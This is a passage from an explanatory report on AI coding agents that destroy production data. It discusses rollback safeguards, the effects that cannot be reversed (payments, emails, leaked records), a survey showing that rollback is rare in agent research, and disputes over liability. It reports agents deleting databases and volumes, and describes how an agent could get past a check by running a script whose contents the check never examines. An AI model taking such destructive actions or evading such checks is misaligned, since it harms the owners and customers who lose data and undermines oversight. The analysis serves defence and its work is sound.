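5. If somebody later finds that it was harmful, the system can restore the saved state.

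Fokou intends the last three steps for mistakes that get past the check. The 280 test attacks measured how well Parallax blocks harmful actions, not how reliably it restores data. The principle is still well supported, because Cassandra's automatic snapshots follow almost the same rule and recovered every dropped or emptied table in Kaya and colleagues' trials. On a hosted database, a copy-on-write branch made just before a migration could serve the same purpose without duplicating the whole database.

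The system has to recognise a destructive action before it can save anything. Parallax examines the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. An agent could write and run a script that deletes records, much as the blocked agent Grigorev described did. Chronicle presumably couldn't determine what to save.

Like any backup, the saved copy also has to be out of reach of whatever destroyed the original. Jarmak warns that a recovery test can succeed even if it depends on a credential that would let a thief destroy the backups too. A team that restores its database every night could therefore still lose both the database and its backups.

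If a database keeps deleted data so that it can be restored, a customer's address may remain in the undo copy until the recovery period ends, even after the customer asks a shop to erase it. A longer period protects better against agents' mistakes but delays complete erasure.

### Messages, payments and leaked data

Restoring a database or deleting a branch doesn't undo what happened outside the database. If an agent puts the wrong prices in a shop's database overnight, the owner can restore the old prices in the morning, but customers will already have paid the wrong ones and received confirmations.

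| Effect | What the owner can do afterwards | What can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted table | Restore a saved copy | Disruption while the data was missing |
| Sent email | Send a correction | The recipient may have read and acted on the original |
| Card payment | Refund it | The customer was without the money until the refund arrived |
| Leaked password | Replace it | Whatever somebody read or changed while it worked |
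| Leaked customer records | Warn the customers | Other people may keep their copies |

A refund or correction compensates for an action without reversing it. Even adequate compensation may be impossible for leaked personal records, because the owner can't make the information secret again. Neither read-only access nor backups prevent this kind of harm, so an agent that can't delete anything may still cause the most lasting damage.

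Fokou acknowledges this limit and recommends requiring a person's approval for outside actions that can't be undone. Approval is a weak safeguard if people see too many requests, as the low refusal rate in Anthropic's study suggested. Reversibility helps prevention by reducing the number of requests. If a system can undo ordinary changes to data, it can request approval only for payments, messages and transfers of sensitive data.

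### How rare rollback is in agent research

*Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026 by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, covers 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while only 27 (about 6%) offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

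The total of 27 combines three different abilities: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a task that stopped halfway, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues write that the ability to undo outside effects is even rarer, so the total overstates how common it is.

The survey covers mainly research on agents' memory and other stored information, so it doesn't measure how many database products can undo a deletion. The share among working systems is probably higher than 6%, because the 435 works include surveys, benchmarks and older psychology papers that couldn't be expected to offer rollback. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, which should have raised the count. They describe the collection as a map of the area, not a complete census.

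After an agent's mistake, a team may restore the database while the agent's own notes still list the change as successful. The agent could later act on those notes. Ding and colleagues argue that a system needs to record, at the time of each action, which stored information led to it. Without such records, a team can restore a corrupted table but may be unable to find the other decisions that depended on it.

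### Disputes about facts and about responsibility

Better data could settle several of these disagreements. Amazon's and Gizmodo's positions depend on whether agents destroy production data more often than people doing the same work, which isn't known. It is also unclear how often narrow permissions interrupt legitimate tasks outside tests, or whether growth in agent activity outweighs the effect of new safeguards. Providers already have some of this data. Railway, for example, could publish how many volumes customers delete through its API each month and how many of those deletions they undo.

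Other disagreements are about who should bear the losses from a mistake. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes Crane's reply to those who blamed PocketOS, which asks whether a driver who paid for airbags that turned out not to exist is at fault for having the accident. The comparison assumes that customers are entitled to expect certain protections from a provider. Critics who think a company must check its own backups reject that assumption, and counting incidents would not settle the disagreement.

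Providers also disagree about who is responsible for preventing these mistakes. Fortune reported that Masad of Replit called the deletion of Lemkin's data "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. He thereby accepted a duty to prevent the mistake, whatever the user did. Amazon, by contrast, attributed its own disruption to user error.

Jarmak proposes holding each party responsible only for what it controls. Under that rule, PocketOS was responsible for leaving its token where an agent could read it, and Railway for what the token allowed and how quickly its API deleted data. The maker of the coding tool controls its approval prompts, and the model's developer controls the model's training. The rule is useful because it stops any one of them from passing the whole blame to another. But a provider can give customers only nominal control by offering a safer setting that few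 of them find.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants permissions, and therefore the unit of accountability. Railway's API received a valid token from PocketOS's account, so in the system's terms the customer deleted the volume. That identifies whose authority the agent used, but not who should pay for the lost bookings. Even if a provider and a customer agreed that one session in a million would destroy a database, they could still disagree about who should bear the loss.
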